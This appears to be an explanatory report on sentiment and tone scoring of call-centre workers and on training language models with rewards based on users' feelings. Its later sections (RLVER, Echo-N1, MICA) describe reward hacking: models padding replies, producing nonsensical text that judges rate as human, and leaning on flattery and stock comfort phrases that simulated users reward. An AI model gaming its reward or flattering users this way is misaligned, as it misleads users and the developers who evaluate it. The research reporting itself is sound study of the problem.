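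If β differs between workers, the ranking can be wrong. A colleague who adds 5 points but whose results depend less on routing (β = 0.2) would settle at 6.25, below the less skilled worker's 8. The calculation also fails if conditions change for other reasons at the same time. For example, if a price cut between the two rounds pleased callers, its effect would look like an effect of the model.

The more basic limit is that retraining can only find the stable signal in the labels. If the labels record callers' politeness, retraining will make the model better at detecting politeness. By Hardt's theorem, some signal survives the feedback loop, but the employer has to make sure that signal is useful.

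### Four causes of drift

Proxy drift is change over time in the relation between a proxy and its target. Workers' adaptation to the score is only one cause. The remedies differ, so a company whose scores have moved needs to know which cause it is dealing with:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Workers prompt callers to say "perfect" | Compare scores with a separate result, such as repeat calls, for similar calls before and after |
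| Changed mix of calls | A chatbot takes over the simple requests | Compare averages within each type of call |
| Model update | The vendor switches to a newer model | Run both versions on the same old recordings |
| Inflated labels | Callers give five stars for service that once earned four | Have people rate old and new calls together without knowing the dates |

A change in the mix of calls can by itself move the average score a long way. Suppose simple calls average +20 and billing disputes average −10. If 70% of calls are simple, the overall average is +11. If a chatbot then handles so many simple calls that they make up only 40% of those remaining, the average falls to +2, even though the average for each type of call is the same. A manager who didn't know about the chatbot might blame the agents for the drop and send them all to empathy training.

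Model updates are the easiest cause to detect if the company keeps its recordings and the vendor announces the change. Their effect can be large. In Michael and colleagues' tests, a newer Gemini model missed most of the frustrated one-word replies that an older one had caught. A call centre that made that switch would see a sudden drop in measured frustration even if its callers felt the same as before.

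Adaptation is the hardest to establish, because a company usually infers it by ruling out the other three. The theory of performative prediction deals mainly with adaptation. In its basic form, it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't account for a changing mix of calls or for workers who get better at gaming the same score from month to month.

### When ratings inflate

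Inflated labels are the best measured of the four. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end.

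To test whether the workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with other signs of satisfaction that could do the worker less harm. For about nine months, the marketplace also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. Private scores fell during that time, while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public.

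The second comparison in effect used a sentiment score. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews without retraining. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the ratings the model predicted rose only to 4.25. So the comments account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and the other 0.61 stars, or 68%, are inflation. The true share may be higher, since written praise can inflate too. A simpler check gave a similar result, with employers who called the work "terrible" giving an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

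The explanation Filippas and colleagues propose is that a bad rating hurts the worker, and some of that hurt comes back to the person who gives it, through complaints or a guilty conscience. In their model, an employer who has had a bad experience still gives a good rating if

b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the value the employer puts on telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker would lose, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels. They argue that inflation then feeds itself. When most workers have five stars, a middling rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become more reluctant to give one. This last step is plausible but doesn't come from the basic version of the model, which has only two ratings. There, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as dishonesty spreads, because a good rating is worth less.

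A change at the marketplace is some evidence that guilt matters. In March 2015 it began publishing averages of the private scores, in batches of five so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers had little to fear from individual workers, so they most likely raised their scores because they didn't want to harm the workers. However, the marketplace made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group.

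Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home-sharing, but Filippas and colleagues separated inflation from real improvement only in the main marketplace they studied. Their published version (2022) attributes "much of" the increase there to inflation. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), goes further, quoting Filippas as saying that ratings rise across marketplaces and that this is "not because people are more satisfied". But the study's figures suggest that about a third of the rise in the main marketplace came from greater satisfaction.

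The company that collects the ratings may have little reason to stop the inflation. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* describes a platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood, which inflated them there. The paper found that one aspect of the inflation increased purchases and sales.

Call-centre surveys have the features that Filippas and colleagues blame for rating inflation, since the caller has just spoken to a person whose pay may depend on the answer. Inflation isn't certain, and the survey ratings in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* were well short of perfect. But where ratings do inflate, retraining a model on them also inflates its predictions. A model trained on the marketplace's 2008 reviews would associate "terrible" with 1.4 stars, and one trained on its 2015 reviews would associate it with 2.4. The newer model would predict current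 ratings more accurately, and a company that relied on it would see predicted satisfaction rise by a full star among customers making the same complaint.

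## Does scoring tone make calls better or worse?

Employers who score tone expect customers to benefit when workers sound warm. Most research on this took place in shops, hotels and restaurants, and measured customers' satisfaction or tips. It is better evidence on whether people like warm service than on whether warm service solves their problems.

### Does warmth please customers?

*Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues, 2006) separated how much an employee smiles from how sincere the smile seems. In simulated service encounters with 223 consumers, actors playing the employees varied both. More sincere displays improved customers' moods, but more smiling had no detectable effect. Software that counts positive words or detects a lively pitch measures something closer to the amount of smiling than to its sincerity.

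*Service with a smile and encounter satisfaction* (2006) examined real encounters and found a somewhat different answer. Coders recorded how strongly employees and customers smiled at three points in each encounter, and 173 customers then filled in a survey. Customers tended to smile back, and those who got stronger smiles were more satisfied. However, this link was explained by their opinion of the service, not their mood. They may have taken a smile as a sign that the employee was doing the job well. Someone who calls about a missing refund can judge that better by whether the refund arrives.

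Sincerity also counts for less when the employee does the job badly. In a simulated hotel check-in, Grandey, Fisk and colleagues (2005, *Is "service with a smile" enough?*) found that a clerk's sincere friendliness made customers more satisfied only if the clerk also handled the check-in competently.

Markus Groth, Thorsten Hennig-Thurau and Gianfranco Walsh (2009) matched surveys from employees and customers for 285 service interactions. Deep acting, where employees try to feel the emotion they show, was associated with better customer evaluations than surface acting. The difference was larger among customers who could tell which kind of acting the employee was doing. Wang and colleagues (2017) found that the effects of the intensity and sincerity of an employee's displayed emotion on customer loyalty also depend on how much the customer wants to understand the situation.

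Employees fake their emotions in between one-third and two-thirds of customer interactions, according to estimates cited in *Frontline Employees' Display of Fake Smiles and Angry Faces* (Lechner, Mathmann and Paul, 2022). The meta-analyses reviewed in the paper, which pool the results of many studies, found no general link between faking and how customers respond. Lechner and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on the customer, and tested this in a field study of tipping and three experiments. Fake smiles did much less damage when customers were confident that they had chosen the right company. Customers who doubt their choice look for evidence about it, and a forced smile adds to their doubt, which leads to regret and then dissatisfaction.

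Price rises and bad reviews weaken this confidence. Callers complaining about a price rise may therefore be the most put off by forced cheerfulness, and workers probably find it hardest to be sincerely cheerful on those calls.

Lechner and colleagues also found that real anger from an employee was worse than a fake smile, even for confident customers. Their results give employers a good reason to stop workers from being hostile, but a much weaker reason to push workers who are already civil to sound warmer. A system that flagged insults might capture much of the benefit without that pressure.

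These findings may not fully apply to phone calls. One sign of a fake smile is that the mouth moves but the muscles around the eyes do not, and a caller can't see either. Callers might miss an act that a restaurant customer would notice, or they might hear it in a phrase the worker has obviously said many times that day.

### What callers can lose

A worker can sound warmer while making more mistakes, as the order-form errors in Goldberg and Grandey's experiment showed. A tone score can also discourage workers from admitting doubt. Suppose a caller asks whether a pension will pay out to an unmarried partner, and the worker isn't sure. "I think so, but let me check" is a good answer. "Absolutely!" sounds more positive, but if it's wrong, the partner could be left without an income.

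Callers sometimes need bluntness. A person whose claim is certain to fail is better off hearing that in the first minute than after ten minutes of sympathy. If a caller is about to send money to a fraudster, the worker should tell them firmly to stop, even if the software marks the warning as negative.

Warm phrases also take time. In a call centre that handles 180,000 calls a year, ten extra seconds per call adds up to 500 hours for the workers and another 500 for the callers. Some of that time is well spent, but a worker who says the same sentence on every call is probably not giving any caller more attention.

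The right tone also depends on the caller. At the financial company that Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, a death came up in 24% of calls. Most people reporting a death would want the worker to be gentle and accurate, and would find an upbeat voice strange. Someone with a serious complaint may also prefer a worker who sounds concerned rather than cheerful.

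Seven current and former call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, told the news organisation CalMatters that managers routinely criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counts towards a monthly performance score. They also said that Kaiser had used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice. CapRadio published the story as *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026).

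One of the nurses, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, spent more than an hour on the phone with a suicidal man because she had to wait for the police to reach him. She tried to make him feel cared for, though she knew the call would throw off her average for weeks. As a union steward, she had also accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that they had done everything right on a call except finish within 15 minutes. She had not seen anyone lose their job over this.

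Kaiser told CalMatters that it uses AI with patient safety in mind and does not assess performance by average handle time. That contradicts the nurses, whose union was starting contract negotiations with Kaiser that month, so both sides had a reason to describe the system in a way that helped their case. The nurses' detailed complaints are also mostly about speed. Sanchez's account is good evidence of the pressure a nurse can feel during an emergency, but it doesn't show that scoring empathy made any nurse's care worse.

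### When trainers see the data

Field studies of feedback from software are more encouraging, though none tested exactly the kind of tone score that worries the nurses. Fouarge and colleagues followed 147 agents, who handled 187,839 calls in 2023 for a large European company that manages pensions and other financial products. Each agent met one-to-one with a trainer about every two weeks. The trainers used to prepare by picking three of the agent's calls, but trainers and agents both complained that these calls were unrepresentative.

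The company then gave trainers data on every call. The software classified each transcript using labels the company had defined in advance, including the topic and whether the agent used certain kinds of words. It also recorded how long the agent talked, stayed silent or put the caller on hold. The trainers decided what to pass on to the agents, who never had direct access to the data.

Trainers for two teams got the data in May, and trainers for two more got it in July. The fifth team served as a comparison until November. Fouarge and colleagues measured how much each team changed after its trainer got the data, then subtracted the change over the same months among agents whose trainers did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes seasonal changes that affect everyone and fixed differences between teams. It gives the wrong answer if the teams would have followed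 different trends even without the data.

The average call became 61 seconds shorter (95% confidence interval roughly 21 to 101 seconds), a drop of just under 10% from 636 seconds. About half of the saving came from less talking, and more than a third from less time on hold. Agents who had worked there for four months or less saved 131 seconds a call, while the others saved 41.

The newer agents saved the most time, about 149 seconds, on the topics they had previously found hardest. This suggests they learned the material and didn't simply rush. Calls are probably better when callers no longer have to wait for the agent to look something up.

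The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. Average ratings rose by 0.44 points from a base of 8.2, but only about 7% of calls got a rating, and the confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.9. Split by experience, ratings rose by 0.46 points for newer agents and fell by 0.30 for the rest, though the fall was not statistically significant. Those two figures could average 0.44 only if nearly all the agents were new, but fewer than half of the agents in the teams that got the data were. Fouarge and colleagues estimated the two groups separately, so the figures don't have to average out exactly, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the overall gain.

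The company also had no measure of whether agents gave correct answers. It did not track how often they resolved a query, because virtually every query got resolved eventually. Its trainers explicitly aimed to bring average call time below 600 seconds, both before and after they had the data. A quick wrong answer would have counted as an improvement, unless the caller found out in time to give a low rating.

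### Five teams, not 147 agents

The company chose whole teams, rather than individual agents, to get the data. If something else happened to one team in June, such as clearing its email backlog, all of its agents could have become faster at once. Fouarge and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each agent's results were independent of the others', which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

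There are only 30 ways to divide five teams into two that start in May, two that start in July and one that waits. Even if the company had chosen the order at random, the most extreme result possible would have had a 1 in 30 chance (about 3.3%) of arising from the random assignment alone. The evidence is therefore much weaker than 187,839 calls might suggest. The company says it had no particular purpose in choosing the order, which is reassuring but doesn't make the order random.

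The reduction in call time is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Calls reached agents at random, so the faster teams were not getting easier callers. Call times fell after both start dates, in teams at different sites, and there was no clear difference in call-time trends beforehand. Several other statistical methods gave similar results.

### The words the company wanted less of

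The software labelled techniques rather than emotions, flagging filler words such as "um" and "just", diminutives such as "sec" for "second", and hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The company regarded all three as poor communication. After trainers got the data, the share of experienced agents' calls containing each one was about 3 to 4 percentage points lower.

Customers did not share all of the company's preferences. When Fouarge and colleagues compared these habits with customers' satisfaction ratings, diminutives were associated with lower ratings, and hedges made almost no difference. Agents who used more filler words got higher ratings, with a difference of about half a point between using them in every call and using them in none. Together, the three habits accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

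This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that agents should say "um" more often. Perhaps relaxed, chatty agents use more filler and customers like them for other reasons. But it does show that a company can train agents out of a reasonable-sounding list of bad habits and achieve very little for customers. Callers benefit if agents say "I think" less often because they now know the answer, but they lose a useful warning if agents have only learned that the phrase sounds weak.

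### Feedback from a machine, and feedback that says so

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, report a randomised experiment with 265 new debt collectors at an Asian financial company. The collectors made 100 calls a day for a month to borrowers whom the company's system assigned at random. Every day they received an email with transcripts of the previous day's calls that contained mistakes, and a suggested alternative for each mistake. The mistakes included vague information, unsuitable attempts at persuasion and insults.

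An AI system wrote the feedback for about half of the collectors, and six experienced managers wrote it for the others. The system and the managers each reviewed five calls per collector per day. The company also told some collectors that the feedback came from AI and others that it came from a manager, regardless of who had really written it. These are the average daily collections in each group, in local currency:

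| | Told it came from AI | Told it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote it | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Collectors who got the AI's feedback brought in 12.9% more money. Those who believed their feedback came from AI brought in 5.4% less, and in a survey afterwards they trusted the feedback less and worried more about AI replacing them. An employer that is honest about its feedback can only choose between AI feedback labelled as AI and human feedback labelled as human. Choosing the AI feedback then brings in 6.9% more, about half of the 12.9% gain.

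One likely reason for the gain is that the AI's emails were more thorough. They listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each mistake. A longer list isn't necessarily better feedback, but the amount of money collected also improved, and that is an independent measure because the AI's assessment of a call had no effect on whether the borrower paid.

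The experiment measured the outcome for the company, not for the borrower. Collectors who stop insulting people and explain the debt clearly are treating borrowers better, but the system also taught them to persuade more effectively. Some borrowers may have paid with money they needed for rent, which the experiment could not detect.

The harm from disclosure was smaller among collectors who had been at the company longer. Tong and colleagues therefore suggest that employers could give AI feedback to veterans and leave novices to human managers. This goes well beyond the data, since no one in the experiment had been there longer than seven months. It also fits poorly with Fouarge and colleagues' results, in which the newest agents gained the most. The results may differ because those agents received the information from a trainer they already knew.

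Xueming Luo, Marco Shaojun Qin, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu (2021) found support for this kind of combination in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*. In their first field experiment, the advantage of an AI coach over a human one was largest for middle-ranked sales agents. The weakest agents got more information than they could absorb, and the strongest disliked taking advice from a machine. In a second experiment, the weakest agents did better when the AI gave them less feedback. In a third, agents coached by both AI and human managers outperformed those coached by only one or the other. Both this research and the debt-collection experiment concerned selling or collecting, where a company can measure results in money, but it is harder to know whether an AI coach is teaching somebody to be considerate.

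### When workers see their own predicted satisfaction

The study closest to sentiment scoring took place at an American software company and appeared online in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in September 2026. Hisham Abdulhalim, Byungyeon Kim, Elie Ofek, Adi Shalev and Talia Tron built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from the transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. They then tested the effect of letting support agents see their own predicted ratings.

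*AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which a comparison group got the usual coaching, while the other agents could also open a dashboard with daily feedback. For some of them, the dashboard included their team's average. Offering the dashboard had limited effects overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but they improved less if it showed the comparison with their team.

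The agents who looked at the dashboard may have been keener to improve, and might have done so without it. Offering the dashboard at random can help separate its effect from the effect of motivation. Suppose the offer raises the average rating by 0.02 points, and one agent in five looks. If the offer makes no difference to agents who never look, the gain among those who do is 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 0.1 points. But this figure would apply only to agents who look voluntarily. Those required to look might ignore the feedback or resent it.

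The comparison with colleagues may have discouraged below-average agents or made above-average ones complacent. Either effect would be a problem for dashboards that rank workers by sentiment. However, the finding comes from one company, and three of the five researchers were current or former employees there.

A larger problem is that the outcome was the model's own prediction of the customer's rating. If an agent interrupts less and the predicted rating goes up, customers may be happier, or the agent may have changed a feature that the model uses without customers noticing. The prediction would rise by the same amount in both cases.

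Models like this can be fairly accurate before anyone tries to influence them. In the support conversations that Potteiger examined, customers whose predicted rating was 5 gave an average of 4.7, and those whose predicted rating was 1 gave 2.0. Predicted satisfaction correlated with actual ratings at 0.47, and sentiment at 0.36. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, the correlation was about 0.65.

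Even so, Potteiger's model found only 31% of the conversations that customers rated badly. A correlation of 0.47 means the predictions account for about 22% of the variation in ratings, so a worker could raise either one without raising the other. The correlation may also change once workers can see their scores.

Both gaming and real improvement would have raised the predicted ratings. Offering agents the dashboard had little effect on those ratings overall, so it probably did not produce a large improvement in service across the whole group. The gain among agents who looked at the dashboard could be real, but confirming it would take surveys or records of solved problems.

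### When does feedback help?

The clearest gains came where the software identified a worker's particular weaknesses and the worker also got help with them. That help came from a trainer in Fouarge and colleagues' study and from suggested wording in Tong and colleagues' study. Both studies found sizeable gains among people in their first months, which makes sense because new workers had the most to learn. A sentiment score of −5 helps much less, because it doesn't tell the worker what went wrong.

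Low stakes may also have helped. The managers who wrote feedback for the debt collectors had no say over promotion or dismissal, which the company left to its human resources department. Fouarge and colleagues' trainers chose what to discuss, so they could ignore a label that made no sense for a particular call. None of the experiments compared high and low stakes, so it is unclear how much this mattered. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives a reason to expect worse results when pay depends on the score.

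No published study seems to have tied workers' pay to a tone score and measured the effect on independent outcomes such as repeat calls, correct answers or customers' own ratings. Employers who say these bonuses improve service and critics who say they make it worse are therefore both relying on indirect evidence.

The experiment would not be very difficult. An employer could score all its workers the same way, randomly choose whose bonuses depend on the score, and count how many callers ring back within a week about the same problem. If 20% of callers normally ring back, then by a standard calculation about 6,400 calls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. The number needed would be higher in practice, because one worker's calls tend to resemble one another. But the company that Fouarge and colleagues studied took almost 190,000 calls in less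 than a year, so a call centre of that size could probably get an answer within a few months.

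## What do language models learn when a user's feelings are the reward?

Developers can build a reward based on users' feelings in three ways. They can score real users' words, voices or facial expressions, train a second model to predict how a user would feel, or have another language model play the user and report a simulated feeling after each reply.

Real feelings are the most direct evidence, but training on them can take thousands of conversations and would expose people to bad early versions of the model. A reward based on voices would also repeat the errors described earlier, such as confusing excitement with anger. Predicted and simulated feelings are easier to obtain, but the reward can rise without anyone feeling better.

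In an early example with real users, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rewarded a chatbot partly for the sentiment of users' replies (*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, 2019). The chatbot learned from a fixed set of saved conversations, without testing new replies on people. The researchers calculated the rewards after the conversations had taken place, so they could try several definitions of a good conversation on the same data.

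Learning from fixed data can make an algorithm overestimate a rare reply, because it never tries the reply and observes the result. Jaques and colleagues therefore used a deliberately low estimate of each reply's future reward. When people talked to the chatbots, those trained with the new method did significantly better than those trained with earlier ways of learning from fixed data. This is evidence for the learning method, but it doesn't show that sentiment is a good reward, since it was only one of several used.

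In *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), Shayegani, Suh and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's own ratings of how much empathy an AI assistant had shown them. This approach does not rely on outside annotators, who often disagreed with customers in the study by Labat and colleagues. Across 672 conversations, people who perceived more empathy were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.64). The model's predictions correlated with the empathy ratings at only 0.43, and so explained about 18% of the variation. Training an assistant to maximize predictions like these could probably raise them a lot without changing what users felt. Shayegani and colleagues used their reward models only for evaluation, and suggested reinforcement learning as a next step.

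People in the same study wanted much more empathy in a distressing situation than when they were learning a skill. A reward that always increases with warmth would therefore train a model to be warmer than people want in many ordinary conversations.

### Training against a simulated user

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, July 2025), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the most fully reported experiment with simulated users. It started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played people with troubles such as academic stress or a conflict with somebody close. Each character had a personality, a backstory and a hidden goal, such as getting sincere praise or advice that would help.

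After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 worked through a fixed list of questions about what the reply was trying to express, whether it suited the hidden goal, and how the character would feel about it. It then raised or lowered an emotion score, e, by up to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and wrote the character's next message to match. At 100 the character said thank you and goodbye. If the score fell too low, the character ended the conversation. The reward for the whole conversation was

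r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the final score. Suppose a character starts at 50 and four replies change the score by +8, +6, −3 and +9. The final score is 70, so the reward is 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tried two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and trained the model both with and without a reasoning step, in which it wrote out a plan before each reply. The first two columns of results below come from new conversations with simulated users, and the third from a standard set of 500 mathematics problems:

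| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning step | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO, reasoning step | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, no reasoning step | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| GRPO, reasoning step | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 |

With PPO and the reasoning step, the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model solved six fewer mathematics problems out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance. Its score for writing code rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6. So the training did little damage to general skills, though none of these tests measured whether the model still gave accurate answers to upset users.

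### More empathy, little advice

The trained models praised users and expressed empathy much more often. In the best model, deeper forms of empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53, apparently the average number of uses per conversation. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every version, and problem analysis was also rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the model moved from well below zero to about +4.

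Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They have some evidence that the model learned when to give advice as well as when to hold back. Early in training, advice lowered the character's emotion score by about 4 points on average, but by the end it raised the score.

In 250 of the 500 training scenarios, the character's hidden goal was to get practical advice, help with self-reflection, a critical analysis of the problem, or an explanation of why other people had behaved as they did. A model that matched its replies to these goals would probably have analysed and advised quite often, so the shortage of advice and analysis looks less healthy.

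It probably didn't because the standard simulated user, according to the paper's appendix, could respond well to general encouragement even when it didn't fit the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises everyone's score by 5, while advice adds 8 for the half who want it and subtracts 6 for the rest. Advice then adds only 1 point on average, so unless the model can tell the two kinds of user apart, it scores higher by encouraging everybody.

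In another 66 scenarios, about 13% of the total, the character believed it had done nothing wrong and wanted the model to agree. The emotion score depended on whether the reply satisfied the character. There was no separate check on whether the character was to blame, so false reassurance could score as high as true reassurance.

Models trained without the reasoning step tended to drift towards stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", much like a call-centre script. They still scored 61.7 and 68.3 on emotional support. The stock phrases can't explain all of those scores, because a language model acting as judge rated one of these models highest for practical solutions. But the simulated users evidently didn't penalise generic comfort enough to stop the models from using it.

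Training with stricter simulated users did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues built a version meant to act more reserved and to respond well when its goal was addressed directly. It reacted positively to 33% of a fixed set of replies, compared with 52% for the standard version. The best model trained with the standard users scored 59.6 on the strict ones, about 20 points lower than on the standard ones. A model trained with the strict users scored only 44.7 on them. A small model may rarely produce a reply that satisfies a strict user, so it gets little information about how to improve.

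### Is the reward verifiable?

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable", by which they mean that their emotion score is consistent and that someone can read the reasoning behind each change in it. AI researchers usually apply the word to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. The emotion score has no correct answer to be compared with. Consistency and readable reasoning are useful, but a language model can be consistently wrong about what would comfort a person.

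In earlier research, the simulator's scores correlated strongly with an established psychological measure of relationships. This is some reason to trust the scores it gives ordinary models, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained specifically to raise those scores, because a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target (Goodhart's law).

Their evidence against reward hacking mainly concerns length. To check for padding, they tracked reply length in 30 test scenarios. The PPO model with the reasoning step began with shorter replies than the version without it, and its replies grew longer only after its emotion scores were already high. The GRPO model with the reasoning step also wrote less than its counterpart for most of the training. Padding therefore probably doesn't explain the gains, but flattery and easy agreement might, since neither requires long replies.

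The larger problem is that DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, and also classified the model's strategies. If DeepSeek-V3 scores a certain kind of praise too highly, the model will learn to give that praise in training and will score well for it again in testing. Testing on new scenarios shows that the model can handle new stories, but not that people would like its replies.

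The best trained model's score also rose by 24 points on the everyday-chat test, where the characters had different aims, such as talking about an interest. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to other kinds of conversation, although its gain on emotional support was much larger, at 66 points. It finished 3 points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on support and 21 points behind on everyday chat. Part of the gain was therefore probably specific to the training scenarios, though a small model may also know less about the things people chat about. The chat test used the same kind of simulator, so it can't rule out a bias shared by both tests.

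### When the reward rose and the replies got worse

NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions, reported a much clearer case of reward hacking in *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted a 32-billion-parameter model to sound more human, so they had general-purpose language models judge whether a person or a machine had written each reply, and rewarded the replies that passed as human.

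The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. One reply ends, in translation, "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, citing the repetition and broken phrases as typical of somebody overcome by emotion.

Zhang and colleagues then trained judges of their own. One version saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation before it. They tested all the judges on ordinary examples and on a collection of strange replies from the failed training:

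| Judge | Correct on ordinary examples | Correct on strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Own judge, reply only | 91% | 91% |
| Own judge, with conversation | 89% | 31% |

The judge given the conversation was the only one that worked in training, even though it missed more than two-thirds of the strange replies. The judge given only the reply looks best in this table, but training with it led to severe reward hacking, with replies that sounded natural but didn't make sense in the conversation. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide here because the training algorithm searches for new replies, including ones that exploit weaknesses the examples didn't test.

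The same thing happened with the reward for empathy. Zhang and colleagues compared a scalar reward model, which outputs a number directly, with a generative one, which writes out its reasoning and then chooses between two replies. The scalar model picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. The generative model did so in 93%, but its answer counted as correct only if it picked the better reply with the pair shown in both orders.

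The scalar model failed quickly in training. Replies grew until they reached the maximum length, because the preferred answers in its training data had usually been longer. With the generative model, the reward rose steadily without the same growth in length.

Two changes made the scalar model harder to exploit, though neither eliminated the problem. The first rewarded a reply for beating a fixed reference answer instead of scoring it on its own, which delayed the hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second gave a reward of 1 if the reply probably beat the reference and 0 otherwise, instead of using the probability itself as the reward. If padding raises the probability of winning from 0.90 to 0.99, the continuous reward rises slightly but the discrete reward stays at 1.

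The generative model already had both protections and worked alongside the reward for sounding human, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from writing out its reasoning. A separate test suggests that the reasoning mattered to some extent. When Zhang and colleagues trained the empathy judge only on whether it reached the right verdict, its training reward soon levelled off and its results on held-out examples got worse. Multiplying that reward by a score for the quality of the reasoning prevented the decline.

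The finished model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the original model failed in all 30. On the company's test of memory, consistency and common sense, the finished model scored 34.6, down from the original's 45.5. The drop came from an earlier stage of training on example conversations, which cut the score to 29.1. Reinforcement learning with the affect reward then recovered some of the loss. Language models also judged the support conversations, including in a qualitative review by an "expert committee" of four language models.

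### Rewarding the change in the user's state

Zhang and colleagues also criticised the simulator behind RLVER because the same agent played the user and set the score. In their own simulation, they withheld the scoring criteria from the model that played the user and required a separate judge to list evidence of progress or harm before scoring.

A later system from the company turned this kind of simulation into a training environment. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, describe a user's unmet needs with three numbers, for understanding (x), emotional support (y) and encouragement to act (z). When all three are zero, the user needs nothing more. The distance from that point is

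φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

and the reward for reply t is the reduction in that distance:

r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t

Suppose a reply moves a distressed user from (6, 8, 0) to (3, 4, 0). The user's distance from (0, 0, 0) falls from 10 to 5, so the reward is 5. Another user starts almost content, at a distance of 3, and a clumsy reply moves them to 4. Rewarding the change in distance gives this reply −1, but rewarding only the final distance would rank it above the first reply, because 4 is less than 5. Final sentiment scores can misrank call-centre agents in the same way.

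The changes over a conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. For a user with a fixed starting point, the total therefore favours the same endings as a final score would, but the individual changes also show which replies helped.

A good reply can upset the user at first. Suppose an awkward question moves the user back by 2, but the answer allows the next reply to move them forward by 6. Zhang and colleagues give half the weight to a reply's immediate effect and half to its return, which is that effect plus later rewards, discounted by 5% per turn. The question's return is −2 + 0.95 × 6 = 3.7, so the model can get credit for asking it. (The algorithm first compares both parts with results from other conversations that began in the same way.) Anything that happens after the conversation ends, such as a decision that turns out well a month later, doesn't count towards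 the reward.

This method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Tencent had used, from 15.7 to 58.2 on the main benchmark of simulated support conversations. GRPO reached only 28.2 when it summed the same measure of change over the whole conversation. Scores on two separate tests of emotional understanding rose much less, from 51.5 to 54.2 and from 54.5 to 55.8. As with RLVER, most of the measured improvement was in the kind of conversation the model had trained on.

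Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with judges from three different developers to check whether the results depended on one judge. The main scores of the resulting models differed by at most 2.7 points. The judges gave different absolute scores to the same conversations but mostly agreed on whether a reply had made the user feel better or worse. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the check would not detect a bias that all three share, such as one toward elaborate sympathy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback this detailed is hard to get outside a simulation, because real users rarely report how they feel after every message.

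### Tests with real users

The largest effects on real users come from a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained two versions of a language model, giving this prediction a different weight in each, then randomly assigned users to one of them or to the original model.

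Users left 9.7% more "Love" reactions on the moderate version's messages than on the original's, and 28% more on the aggressive version's. Because the assignment was random, the training very likely caused the increases. They were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

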